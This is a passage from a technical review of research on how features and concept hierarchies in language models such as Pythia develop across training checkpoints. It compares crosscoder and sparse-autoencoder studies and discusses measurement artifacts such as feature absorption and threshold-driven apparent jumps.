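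Clatterbuck and Gentry propose a definition of when new concepts are incommensurable with old ones, for concepts that occupy regions in a space of similarities. They suggest, as a working assumption, that natural concepts are convex regions, meaning that anything lying between two members is also a member. Two systems are then incommensurable if the convex regions of one are not the convex regions of the other. Clatterbuck and Gentry describe how labels could cause this. A learner who arranges animals by appearance places whales near fish. If other people call whales, cows and mice "mammals", the learner can add a new dimension that separates the mammals from everything else. Later groupings will depend on a space in which whales and fish are far apart.

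This definition is stricter than a count of reversed triplets. In the example with the canary and the rose, training stretches the kind dimension relative to the color dimension. All four triplets reverse, but stretching keeps convex regions convex, so the yellow things still form a natural group. The two stages would be incommensurable only if training bent the space, or flattened the color dimension until yellow and red things overlapped. Testing Rogers and McClelland's suggestion this way would require checking whether the red things still occupy a convex region in the later network. If they do, the network has reorganized its hierarchy without losing the concepts the earlier one depended on.

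## What happens to features during language model training

The small network of plants and animals had only 16 items, so Rogers and McClelland could draw its whole tree at any point in training. Researchers studying language model training have mostly followed individual features instead. Their work is the main evidence on which of the two views fits real pretraining. But a feature is not a branch of a tree, so for each result we have to ask which items move closer together or further apart.

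### One list of features for many checkpoints

Ge and colleagues ran the same text through 32 checkpoints of a model and gave the resulting activity to one crosscoder. Let a_θ(x) be the activity vector that checkpoint θ produces for a token x. The crosscoder turns all 32 vectors into a single list of feature activations,

f(x) = σ(Σ_θ E_θ a_θ(x) + b)

and then rebuilds each checkpoint's activity from that list:

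â_θ(x) = D_θ f(x) + b_θ

Here E_θ and D_θ are tables of weights, b and b_θ are constants, and σ keeps most activations at zero. The list f(x) is the same for every checkpoint, but each checkpoint has its own decoder D_θ. Column i of that decoder, written d_i, is the direction of feature i at that checkpoint. Training the crosscoder minimizes

Σ_θ ‖a_θ(x) − â_θ(x)‖² + λ Σ_θ Σ_i Ω(f_i(x)·‖d_i‖)

The first part is the error in the rebuilt activity. The second is a penalty on active features, where Ω is a smooth substitute for counting them and λ sets the penalty's size. If a feature plays no role at some checkpoint, a long column for that checkpoint would increase both parts, so training shrinks the column almost to zero. The column's length therefore indicates how strongly the feature is present. Ge and colleagues checked this against simple classifiers trained on the model's activity.

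The indicator is imperfect because the penalty can shrink a feature unevenly and make a shared feature look specific to one condition, according to *ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to study how language changes. Still, a crosscoder can find features that disappear during training, which a dictionary fitted only to the last checkpoint, as in *The Birth of Knowledge* (2025), would tend to miss. Crosscoders also work on weights. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) applies them to the weights that turn a model's activity into predictions, one vocabulary entry at a time.

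A crosscoder feature responds to the same tokens throughout training because all checkpoints share the feature activations f(x). If a model reclassified whales from fish to mammals, a feature for fish and whales would fade and one for fish alone would grow, but no feature would change its members.

A tree can also regroup without any feature appearing or disappearing. If the features' directions are perpendicular, the squared distance between items x and y at one checkpoint is

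Σ_i (f_i(x) − f_i(y))² ‖d_i‖²

The hierarchy can change even when the features last throughout training. In the example of the canary, sunflower, robin and rose, suppose one feature has activation 1 on yellow things and another has activation 1 on animals. If the yellow feature's column has length 2 and the animal feature's column has length 1 early in training, and the lengths later swap, all four triplets reverse.

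### Before and after step 1,000

Ge and colleagues studied a middle layer in each of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They used all 20 checkpoints before step 10,000 and 12 later ones, out of 154 available. Most features developed in one of two ways.

Initialization features exist in the random starting weights and respond to particular tokens. They weaken suddenly around step 128, recover, and then gradually fade. Emergent features mostly begin to form around step 1,000 and peak at many different times after that.

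Most emergent features, once formed, were present at more than 60 percent of the checkpoints. This is close to the maximum because the checkpoints are concentrated in early training. A feature that appears at step 1,000 and never fades is present at 21 of the 32, or 66 percent. Most features that form in Pythia evidently persist, as expected under the refinement view, although the canary example shows that changes in their relative strengths could still regroup items.

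More complex features tended to peak later in training. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, rated 100 emergent features from 1 (simple) to 5 (complex) after seeing the text that activated them most. The ratings correlated with the training step at which each feature peaked (r = 0.309). This correlation is weak and accounts for only about a tenth of the variation.

In the larger model, features that simple rules can identify appeared in a clearer order. Features that respond to the previous token arose mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and features that help continue a repeated pattern or depend on the wider context arose mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Like the order in which models learn skills, this order does not run from broad to narrow, because a feature for text about computers is not a kind of previous-token feature, or the reverse.

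The training loss falls fastest before most features have formed, so the early progress must come from something else. Ge and colleagues found that the models' predictions quickly came to match the frequencies of single tokens and token pairs, and that the loss approached the lowest value a model could reach from these frequencies alone. They propose that pretraining has a statistical learning phase, in which the model learns such frequencies, and then a feature learning phase, in which it packs many sparse features into the same space.

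### The turn in feature directions

The features that Ge and colleagues tracked rotate by almost 90 degrees around step 1,000. If they all rotated together, the concept tree would stay the same.

Another measurement in the same paper suggests that this is not all that happened. Ge and colleagues calculated how much of the space each feature has to itself:

D_i = ‖d_i‖² / Σ_j (u_i · d_j)²

where u_i is d_i rescaled to length 1. A feature perpendicular to all others has D_i = 1, and two features with identical columns have ½ each. A joint rotation preserves every length and angle, so it cannot change D_i. Yet the total over all features first fell and then rose around the turn, eventually reaching about 70 percent of the available dimensions in the smaller model. Some lengths or angles must therefore have changed. Old features faded and new ones grew in this period, which could explain the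 change in the total, so it does not show whether the features present on both sides of the turn kept their relations to one another.

The sharp turn may reflect most features first appearing rather than established features changing direction. Ge and colleagues report average directions for emergent features, which barely exist before step 1,000. The direction of a nearly absent feature is mostly noise, and two unrelated directions in a 768-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular.

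After the turn, the evidence points more clearly to a change of code. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained separate sparse autoencoders at seven checkpoints of two Pythia models and matched features that were active on the same tokens. They selected about 50 long-lived features in each model. At step 1,000, these features were already active on much the same tokens as at the end of training, but their directions were still almost unrelated to their final ones. The stable activity follows from the selection, because a feature counted as long-lived only if its pattern of activity stayed similar from one checkpoint to the next. The selection does not explain the late change in direction, which shows that the model can change a feature's code while the feature stays active on much the same tokens.

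So the turn at step 1,000 changed more than the code, but nobody has shown that it rebuilt a concept hierarchy. The model may have had few concepts before then. It could still have grouped words by something else, such as how common they are. "Dog" would then be closer to "house" than to "poodle", and a later grouping by meaning would move it closer to "poodle". The crosscoder stores every feature direction at every checkpoint, so researchers could begin to check this without training anything new.

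### Several features for one rule of grammar

In "The teachers near the desk are", the verb has to agree with "teachers" and not with the nearer noun "desk". Ge and colleagues traced how the 160-million-parameter model handles such sentences. They compared each sentence with a version in which singular and plural were swapped, and estimated how much each feature contributed to the preference for the correct verb:

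contribution = [f_i(x) − f_i(x̃)] · ∂m/∂f_i

where x̃ is the swapped sentence and m is the model's preference for the right verb form over the wrong one.

Two features that respond to plural nouns appeared first, one specialized for plural subjects. The next feature responds to compound subjects and to phrases such as "near the desk". Two features that are active at the end of such phrases appeared after that, one more accurate than the other. These last three features each contributed most at a different time in training. At every stage, a few dozen features were enough to explain the behavior. Removing them destroyed the model's ability, and keeping only them restored most of it.

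The general feature for plural nouns and the special one for plural subjects both emerged early, and there is no sign that one split off from the other, although having both resembles differentiation. Later in training, the model replaces one way of finding the subject with another, but it still sorts subjects into singular and plural. The mechanism therefore changes without altering the hierarchy, which shows that a feature can become less important while the model still makes the distinction it served.

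### From spellings to categories

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut studied grammatical agreement in three models with about a billion parameters each: Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual model BLOOM. They chose checkpoints where accuracy or internal activity changed markedly, and fitted crosscoders to two or three of them at a time. One set of three Pythia checkpoints came after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training. Pythia trains on about 2 million tokens per step, so the first two fall on either side of step 1,000.

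To find out when a feature mattered, they estimated how much the model's preference for the correct verb would fall if the feature's activation were zero. They call this the indirect effect (IE). A feature's relative indirect effect at checkpoint k is its share of the total over the three checkpoints:

RelIE_k = |IE_k| / (|IE_1| + |IE_2| + |IE_3|)

Some of the features in Pythia were the following:

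| What activates the feature | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ending "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| "man", sometimes inside words such as "manned" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "scientists" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Names and titles of several words | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

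Influence shifted from features for particular strings of letters to features for grammatical categories. New features kept gaining influence long after accuracy had stopped improving. The shares measure a feature's effect on one task, so the "man" feature may have existed at 4 billion tokens even though it had almost no effect on that task.

Pythia is better compared with the network that first grouped its items by color and later by kind than with the small networks that separated animals from plants before birds from fish. Those small networks went from general to specific, and Pythia seems to do the reverse. But a feature for "man" that also responds to "manned aircraft" groups words by spelling, which cuts across their meanings rather than picking out a narrow category. If spelling dominates the similarities early in training, "man" would be closest to "manned" at first and to "people"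 later. Bayazit and colleagues did not measure these similarities, so this shift is a prediction from their results.

Features for different languages may show coalescence more directly. After 6 billion tokens, BLOOM still had features specific to one language, including one for English main verbs. It also had some features shared across languages, such as one for words meaning "boss" in English, French, Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi. Bayazit and colleagues counted how many of the ten features that mattered most for agreement in each language were shared with other languages. For English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, the overlap dipped slightly at 55 billion tokens and was clearly higher at 341 billion. Arabic and Hindi shared fewer features with the others, and most of the features Hindi shared concerned punctuation and parentheses.

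*How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) describes a similar course in a model trained on English and Japanese. Most early features were active on random tokens from both languages and had no clear meaning. By the middle of training, more features were specific to one language. Later, features that respond to the same thing in both languages became more common. Among the 100 features the researchers examined at each checkpoint, those for single tokens increased first and those for groups of related words later.

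Coalescence of this kind could reverse many triplets. For example, a model that groups words mainly by language pairs the English "dog" with "cat" and the French "chien" with "chat". If it later groups them mainly by meaning, "dog" pairs with "chien" and "cat" with "chat", and all four triplets of these words reverse. But a model could also add features for meanings that both languages share while keeping English and French far apart. "Dog" and "chien" would then become more similar without becoming nearest neighbors. The counts of shared features are compatible with both outcomes.

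The bilingual model's mixed features also resemble the children's fused concept of weight and density, in that distinctions appear only after an undifferentiated stage. The resemblance is weak because the children's fused concept had an orderly role in their thinking, while the model's early features had no clear meaning.

### When training pushes on a concept

A crosscoder shows when a feature is present, but not whether the training objective still affects it. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) distinguished between the two in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*. They studied 12 concepts at 19 checkpoints of the Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The concepts included parts of speech, named entity types, broad noun categories and token frequency.

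At each checkpoint they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a concept from the model's activity. The probe uses k of the d dimensions in the activity. They then computed the gradient g, which shows how a small change in the activity would affect the loss on the next token, and measured how much of it lies in the probe's dimensions:

π = Σ‖Uᵀg‖² / Σ‖g‖²

where the columns of U span those dimensions. Random dimensions would on average capture a share of k/d. The logarithm to base 2 of π divided by k/d is therefore 0 if the loss is no more sensitive to the concept than to anything else, 1 if it is twice as sensitive, and 2 if it is four times as sensitive. From this they subtracted the same score for a control probe that learned arbitrary labels for words. They call the difference Concept Energy.

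Concept Energy usually peaked before the probe's performance rose most steeply, as it did for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one. But when Wang and colleagues used the step at which half of the total energy had accumulated instead of the peak, that step came before the steepest rise for only 4 of the 12 concepts in each model.

For most of the grammatical and semantic concepts, the peak came between steps 64 and 1,000, so the model learns more than token counts during the statistical phase that Ge and colleagues describe. In the 410-million-parameter model, the first peak for subject-verb agreement came around steps 300 to 360, which is also when its probe improved fastest. The model's accuracy on agreement rose fastest later, near step 1,400. Concepts seem to form in the model's activations before they are distinct enough to affect behavior, and perhaps before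 a crosscoder can identify them as features.

About 45 percent of the curves for individual layers had more than one peak, so the loss often returned to a concept that a probe could already read well. This could be due to reorganization, further refinement, or maintenance of the concept while the surrounding code changes. The probes cannot distinguish these cases because they learned the same human labels at every checkpoint, and they would miss a way of sorting nouns that nobody had labeled.

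A model can move away from an early basis for prediction and still represent it, as token frequency shows. The two models' predictions were closest to plain token frequencies at steps 256 and 128 and then moved away from them. A probe could still read a token's frequency from the activity just as well, so later training did not reduce translatability, at least for this concept. Similarly, in the small network trained on plants and animals, color stopped determining the groups but remained a property the network could still output.

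### Which features the model depends on

A feature can be easy to track without affecting the model's predictions much. Stecher and colleagues tested this by removing whole groups of features from four layers at once and measuring the rise in prediction error in nats, the usual unit of training loss. They compared the long-lived features, which are active on many tokens, with two other groups of about the same size.

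| Features removed | Pythia 160M | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|
| Long-lived features | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Features with a similar place in the hierarchy but a shorter history | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Features with no others below them, active about as often | −0.01 | 0.24 |

The long-lived features mattered most in both models, but in the smaller model the uncertainty ranges for the first two groups overlap, so the difference between them may be due to chance. In the larger model, features at the bottom of the hierarchy mattered more than the short-lived ones above them, so a feature's importance does not simply follow from its position.

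Stecher and colleagues also returned the long-lived features to the directions they had at step 1,000, leaving the rest of the trained model unchanged. This did about as much damage as removing the features, because the rest of the model had adapted to the new directions and could no longer use the old ones.

Many of these features respond to character boundaries, parts of words, or phrases that connect sentences. The character-boundary features account for most of the damage. Because these features are not concepts such as animal or plant, their early appearance and persistence show that Pythia has a stable base, but not that its categories of things are stable.

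Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, studied the same problem without following individual features. They took eight checkpoints of each of seven models, used four standard methods to split the models' activity into components, and searched for a small weighted selection of components that would preserve a chosen target. They needed 73 percent of the available components, counted by weight, to preserve the activity itself, but only 6.6 percent to preserve the model's predictions, with accuracy falling by less than one percentage point.

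When Bernas and colleagues rebuilt the activity from this small selection, the result was almost as far from the original as if they had replaced every vector with the average. Most of the variation in the activity therefore had little effect on the predicted word. They tested only one prediction per text, so the variation may still matter for later words.

The result matters when extracting a tree from a model, because distances between vectors count all variation equally, whether or not the model uses it. Two checkpoints could give different trees just because unused variation changed, or the same tree even though the small part of the variation that drives predictions now groups the items differently.

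### Learning and forgetting new concepts

Developers often continue pretraining a model on new material, which can disturb what it has already learned. Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, took 1,000 real concepts and their relations from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, and gave each concept an invented name. For example, a model might learn that an unfamiliar word names something that can run and has four legs. They trained GPT-2 Large and three newer models on these statements, then on invented biographies to make the models forget the statements.

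Concepts that a model had learned more strongly tended to lose more in the second phase. For each concept, Yao and colleagues extracted a circuit, a small set of connections that preserves at least 70 percent of the model's performance on that concept. These circuits became denser as the model learned and for a short time after it began to forget, then thinned out.

Similar concepts also interfered with one another. GPT-2 Large gave correct answers an average probability of 0.76 when it learned a concept together with the least similar ones, but only 0.58 with the most similar ones. The other models showed the same pattern, and the circuits of similar concepts overlapped more. In the small linear network, extra training on the dog made the answers for the sparrow worse once the network began to separate mammals from birds. If interference increases with similarity, new data should disturb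 the distinctions between close relatives more than those between animals and plants.

However, if a model no longer tells two invented animals apart, their triplets become unresolved, but neither animal has moved to another branch. Yao and colleagues did not test whether the models arranged the invented concepts in a hierarchy. They found that learning which things are kinds of others made synonyms and antonyms easier to learn. After training on such relations, the models scored 64 percent higher on synonyms and antonyms than after the same amount of training on biographies.

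Sobotka and colleagues show that a model can lose a hierarchy in the same way it loses single facts. When they stopped mixing sentences about their eight invented entities into the training text, the models lost both the facts and the tendency to generalize along the tree within a few hundred steps. Most features in Ge and colleagues' study probably last much longer because ordinary text keeps supplying evidence for them, so their stability may depend as much on the constancy of the data as on the model.

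### Comparing the trees themselves

Several studies come close to comparing hierarchies across checkpoints. Stecher and colleagues placed one feature above another if it was active on most of the tokens that activated the other. By the end of training, 64 percent of the active features in the smaller model and 53 percent in the larger one were connected, directly or through other features, to the long-lived ones. New features attached to older ones, as the refinement view would predict. But nearly all the links among the long-lived features reflected overlapping contexts rather than strict inclusion, so few resemble the link from canary to bird. The rule for matching features across checkpoints also hides movement between branches, because a feature that changes too many of its members is counted as one feature disappearing and another appearing.

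*Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) compares a model trained on text from an artificial grammar with the grammar's known tree during training. The model learned the shallow levels of the grammar first and the deeper ones later, until distances in its middle layers closely matched distances in the tree. This fits refinement, but the tree describes how the parts of a sentence fit together, not how kinds of things are related. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) compares 30 checkpoints of a language model from the Allen Institute for AI with the untrained model and finds a general trend with inconsistencies between checkpoints, but an overall comparison cannot show which items moved.

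Jian and Manning followed verb classes at only two levels, and Sobotka and colleagues used a tree of eight invented names. Nobody seems to have extracted a tree of everyday concepts at each checkpoint of an ordinary pretraining run and counted the reversed triplets.

The experiment would take fairly little compute. Researchers could choose 200 nouns, which give 1,313,400 triplets, including many that can be grouped in conflicting ways, such as whales and bats, common and rare names for similar things, singular and plural forms, and words with the same meaning in two languages. They would run the same sentences through every checkpoint, average each noun's vectors at a fixed layer, and compare the resulting similarities. The sentences should not suggest a grouping, because Sobotka and colleagues found that a few examples in a prompt can override the groups a model learned in training.

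To keep noise from counting as reversal, researchers could split the sentences in half and count a triplet as resolved only if the same pair is closest in both halves. They could repeat the analysis using only the components that affect predictions, selected as Bernas and colleagues did. They could also briefly train copies of each checkpoint on a new property of one noun and test which other nouns the copies extend that property to. The two views predict different results, and a third result would be expected if only the encoding had changed.

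| Measurement | Only the code changes | Refinement | Reorganization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triplets resolved differently | Almost none | Almost none | Many, mostly where the old and new groupings disagree |
| Triplets newly resolved | Few | Many | Possibly many |
| Spread of a new property | Stays the same | Becomes narrower within the same groups | Moves to different neighbors |

Pythia's only checkpoints near the turn are at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000, so a temporary grouping that lasted a few hundred steps could fall between them. A run saved as often as the one Jian and Manning followed would be a better place to look for an early hierarchy that the model later replaced.

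## What the measurements can and cannot show

A skeptic can argue that much of the apparent reorganization comes from the measurement methods, and saving checkpoints more often would not settle whether this is true. Feature dictionaries, clustering programs and test scores all impose some structure on the results. Any of them can make steady learning look like a sudden reorganization, and some can hide a sudden reorganization that did happen.

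### One dictionary for 25 checkpoints

*The Birth of Knowledge*, by Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, reports some of the largest changes found in Pythia. They gave the 12-billion-parameter model 26,074 multiple-choice exam questions, on subjects from physics to law, at each of 25 checkpoints. They fitted a sparse autoencoder to the model's activity at the final checkpoint and used a language model to label the autoencoder's features. Then they counted how many of the labeled features were active at the earlier checkpoints.

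In the first 1,000 steps, fewer than 3 percent of features were active. That share rose by 19.4 percentage points by step 5,000 and by another 17.5 between steps 10,000 and 20,000. It fell by 31.8 points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, then rose by 55.9 points over the next 10,000 steps. By the end it was above 99 percent. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that the fall was either a reorganization of features or a temporary slowdown in learning.

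The choice of dictionary is another possible explanation. The dictionary came from the final checkpoint, so it contains only features that exist at the end of training, in their final directions. The count therefore leaves out any concept the model used at step 5,000 and later dropped. It also misses a concept the model had all along but encoded in a different direction, until that direction matches the one in the dictionary.

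The autoencoder also allowed only one of its 512 features to be active for each question, the one with the largest response. Suppose the model's activity consists of two numbers, each feature responds to one of them, and two questions produce (2, 1) and (1, 2). Each question activates a different feature. If training adds 3 to the first number for both questions, the activity becomes (5, 1) and (4, 2), and both questions activate the first feature. One concept seems to have vanished, although the distance between the questions has not changed. A shared shift like this could have caused the fall at step 30,000. Researchers could check by subtracting the average activity at each checkpoint before applying the dictionary.

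The labels are also loose. A label passed if a language model could use it to tell five questions that activated the feature from five that did not, with at most one mistake. One chemistry feature is labeled "Free Radicals and Psychoanalysis", and the curve for history depends on just three features, labeled "Social Dynamics and Influence", "Comparative Analysis" and "Ethical and Cultural Positions".

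The share of concepts activated jumped even more across model sizes. Models with fewer than 200 million parameters activated under 5 percent of the concepts. Between 160 million and 410 million parameters, the share rose by 92.9 points to about 95 percent. Sawmya and colleagues conclude that a model needs a minimum capacity to store such concepts.

To apply the largest model's dictionary to a smaller model, they first had to rotate the smaller model's activity into the larger space. They chose the rotation W that minimizes

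‖X_small W − X_12B‖

where each row of X is the activity for one question. A rotation cannot change how similar a model's questions are to one another, so it cannot make two models agree if they relate the questions differently. In the 14-million-parameter model, the similarities between questions had a correlation of only 0.34 with those in the largest model. This correlation rose sharply from 410 million parameters onward, which is also where the concepts seemed to appear.

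The smaller models may lack the concepts, or they may have them but arrange the questions differently. The count would be low in both cases, but the two sizes would have different hierarchies only in the second. Fitting a separate dictionary to the 160-million-parameter model would help distinguish the two cases.

Sawmya and colleagues show that Pythia's activity approaches its final arrangement unevenly, and something substantial probably changed between steps 20,000 and 40,000. They call their work mainly descriptive and acknowledge that their method could miss important changes in features.

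### A dictionary that covers the whole of training

He, Shen and colleagues tested the effect of fitting a dictionary to a single checkpoint in *Learning to Read Out*. They studied the readout, a table of weights with one row for each vocabulary entry. A model scores token v as the next token by calculating

score = h · w_v

where h is the activity in the last layer and w_v is the token's row. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia, an autoencoder fitted to the final readout reconstructed that readout well but failed on early checkpoints. A crosscoder fitted to 32 checkpoints together could reconstruct both early and late ones. The early readouts therefore had structure that the final dictionary missed. This test used weights rather than activity, so it does not prove that the same thing happened with the exam questions, but it makes the concern much more serious.

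A crosscoder's results also depend on how researchers set it up. In the main crosscoder for the one-billion-parameter Pythia, 24 percent of features peaked early and then decayed. When He and colleagues fitted another crosscoder to the same model without the checkpoints before step 256, that share fell to 0.02 percent. In the 160-million-parameter model, the share of features that persisted throughout training ranged from less than 1 percent to 83 percent, depending on dictionary size and penalty settings. The persistence that Ge and colleagues found in Pythia's activity needs to be checked across different checkpoints and settings before it can count as evidence for the refinement view.

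The timing of change was much more stable. He and colleagues combined six measures, including how far features rotated and how much their strengths changed between neighboring checkpoints. In 20 of 21 Pythia dictionaries, the combined change stood out most between steps 512 and about 1,600. To test whether this was a coincidence, they shifted the six measures in time independently 200 times, which preserved each measure's ups and downs but broke any link between them. In the two smaller Pythia models, the real peak stood out more than the peak in any shifted version. The evidence was weaker for the 6.9-billion-parameter model (p = 0.04), and for OLMo 2 the peak was not clearly different from chance (p = 0.12).

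They call this period a reorganization because many features changed together. They did not see words change neighbors, but they did observe differentiation. They trained simple classifiers to recognize 35 broad kinds of word, such as nouns for animals, from the readout rows of the 160-million-parameter model. Median accuracy rose from 50 percent, which is chance, before the model's training to 87 percent at the end. All 35 kinds had become recognizable by step 1,000. The same model seemed to have almost none of the exam concepts. Both results can be true because kinds of word are simpler than exam subjects, but the model clearly has some broad categories.

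The readout also affects when a model appears to learn something. At step 1,000, the one-billion-parameter Pythia continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "is". Applying the readout from the end of training to the same activity gives "are". In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, a classifier could identify singular and plural subjects almost perfectly by step 512, when the model's verb predictions were still at chance. A model's answers can therefore improve because of a better readout rather than a new concept.

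To test this causally, He and colleagues trained small models that differed only in how fast the readout learned. Quadrupling the readout's learning rate moved the median peak of its features from step 64 to step 32, and quartering it moved the peak to step 128. The final losses were nearly the same, so the timing of an early transition can depend on a training setting that has little effect on how well the finished model predicts text.

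### Features that split, merge and go missing

A larger dictionary often splits one feature into several, even when the model has not changed. *A is for Absorption*, a 2024 paper by Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, gives the example of a mathematics feature that splits into algebra, geometry and other branches. Researchers can avoid mistaking such a split for differentiation by using dictionaries of the same size at each checkpoint, or a single crosscoder.

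Chanin and colleagues also describe absorption, a problem that affects hierarchies in particular. Suppose a model represents a canary as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "bird" and one for "canary". An autoencoder can use a feature for each direction, with activations that add up to 2. It can also use one feature that points along the sum, with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. Both reproduce the model's activity exactly, but the single feature incurs a smaller penalty. Training therefore favors a canary feature that includes "bird", along with a bird feature that does not activate for canaries.

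"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every language model autoencoder tested, including hundreds published by other researchers. In one for Google's Gemma 2 2B, a feature that seemed to detect words starting with S did not respond to "short", which had its own feature. Removing the "starts with S" direction from the "short" feature stopped it from contributing to the model's answer about the word's first letter. Changing the autoencoder's dictionary size or sparsity penalty did not solve the problem.

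Absorption can make a concept appear to change branches when it has not. Under the rule that Stecher and colleagues used to link features, a canary feature that has absorbed "bird" no longer belongs under the bird feature, because the bird feature does not activate on canaries. If absorption starts partway through training, the canary seems to leave the bird branch while the model still represents it as a bird. Measuring distances in the model's activity avoids this problem, because the activity contains the bird direction whichever feature carries it. Chanin and colleagues found that simple classifiers trained on the activity recognized first letters better than any autoencoder feature did.

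In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) give two reasons to doubt some researchers' hope that a large enough dictionary would reveal a model's true basic features. They moved features between dictionaries of different sizes and found that the larger ones contained entirely new features as well as finer versions of old ones, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. They then used a second autoencoder to break down the features of the first. It split a feature for Einstein into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", so the features in the larger dictionaries were not basic.

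Their example of colored shapes shows how this can affect a hierarchy. A small dictionary may have three features for colors and three for shapes. A larger one may have nine, one for each combination, because then each object needs only one active feature. In the small dictionary, a blue square shares a color feature with a blue circle and a shape feature with a red square, but in the large one, all nine objects activate different features and no two are more alike than any others. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. When comparing checkpoints, a claimed reorganization should appear at more than one dictionary size, though the dictionary used does not have to be the only correct one.

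A more basic worry is that a dictionary can seem meaningful without capturing what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activity from 3,200 known features, some common and many rare. Three of the four types of autoencoder they tested accounted for 71 percent of the variation but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, almost all of them common. On real activity from Gemma, dictionaries with some parts fixed at or near random values scored 0.87 for how easily their features could be explained, compared with 0.90 for normal dictionaries.

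In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues fitted normal autoencoders to Pythia models with random weights and often got interpretability scores similar to those for trained models. A feature with a sensible label is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned a concept.

Some dictionaries are still useful despite these results. In the artificial test, the fourth type recovered 43 percent of the features, and nearly all of them when every feature was equally common. On Gemma, the normal dictionaries still did slightly better on three of the four measures. Studies of training can easily include the comparison that Heap and colleagues recommend, because the checkpoint from step 0 is a model with random weights. Ge and colleagues' crosscoder already included it.

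Features may not always be single directions. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 arranges the days of the week in a circle. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained autoencoders on points from a circle, an example of what they call a feature manifold. The autoencoders divided the circle into short arcs and used a separate feature for each. More features gave shorter arcs and a slightly lower loss, so a circle that appears often in the data could use up features that rarer concepts need. In one simulation, a dictionary with room for 100 million features found only 3 million.

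Michaud and colleagues do not know whether this happens in real models. When they also varied the points' distance from the center, extra features soon stopped improving the autoencoders.

Concepts arranged in a circle, such as the days of the week, are hard to represent as a tree even without an autoencoder. Tuesday is as close to Monday as to Wednesday, but a clustering program has to group it with one of them first. A tiny change in the activity can then move Tuesday from Monday's group to Wednesday's and reverse a triplet, even though the circle hasn't changed. Counting near-ties as unresolved prevents this error.

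### How many reversals to expect by chance

Clustering programs return a tree for any input, so an early tree may be unrelated to the later one. If the trees are unrelated and both resolve every triplet of items, the closest pair will differ between them in about two thirds of the triplets.

An untrained network has no hierarchy to reorganize, but a high count of reversed triplets would make it seem to reorganize enormously during training. The count is evidence of reorganization only if the early tree is reliable, which several comparisons can help establish.

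| Comparison | Mistake it guards against |
|---|---|
| Trees from two halves of the sentences at one checkpoint | Counting noise as reversal |
| The tree at step 0 | Crediting training with groups that come from spelling or random weights |
| Shuffled labels among words of similar frequency and length | Taking a tree of common and rare words for a tree of concepts |
| Neighboring checkpoints late in training | Taking ordinary drift for a major change |

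He and colleagues used the third comparison for their 35 kinds of word. They shuffled the category labels among tokens with similar frequency, length and other surface properties, then retrained the classifiers. By step 512, the real categories were easier to recognize than nearly all the shuffled ones for 33 of the 35 kinds, and by step 1,000 for all 35. The classifiers had therefore learned more than word frequency and length.

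A model that groups words first by frequency and later by meaning has still reorganized the similarities among them. The shuffled comparison shows only that the early groups were not based on meaning.

### What a sudden change proves

In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that the scoring method caused many of the sudden jumps in test scores that had seemed to be good evidence that new abilities emerge abruptly. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all of them are right. A model that gets each token right 70 percent of the time, independently of the others, gets only 3 percent of answers right. At 90 percent per token it gets 35 percent of answers right, and at 99 percent it gets 90 percent. The model improves steadily on single tokens, but its score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply.

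The count of active exam concepts has a similar weakness. It includes only the feature with the largest response to each question, so a small change in activity can switch many questions to a different feature at once. A graded measure, such as the size of each feature's response, would show whether the underlying change was really sudden.

Many researchers also plot training on a logarithmic scale, which makes a steady gain over the whole run look like a late surge. On this scale, the first 1,000 steps of a Pythia run take up more space than the last 100,000. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports a distinct early transition in a small model that is visible on a linear scale, so the logarithmic axis doesn't explain it, though thresholds in the measurement still might.

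A graded score, which smoothly measures the model's preference for the right answer, still depends on the readout, as He and colleagues point out. The score can rise because the readout has changed, even if the underlying activity has not.

Some jumps in behavior are real but have a gradual cause. In grokking, a network first memorizes its training examples and fails on new ones, then much later suddenly begins to get the new ones right. Neel Nanda and colleagues examined a small transformer that learned a form of clock arithmetic this way. They worked out how it solved new problems and measured that method's strength throughout training. The method had been growing steadily stronger well before the network's answers improved, and the jump came when the network discarded what it had memorized. The method replaced memorization over a long period in which both were present.

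A smooth curve can also hide abrupt changes. The overall loss is an average over many examples, so if different groups of examples improve suddenly at different times, the average can still fall smoothly. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) describes a case in which researchers suppressed a grammar-related attention pattern while training a version of the language model BERT. The model went through a series of clear breakthroughs on phrases of different lengths, while its overall loss fell smoothly.

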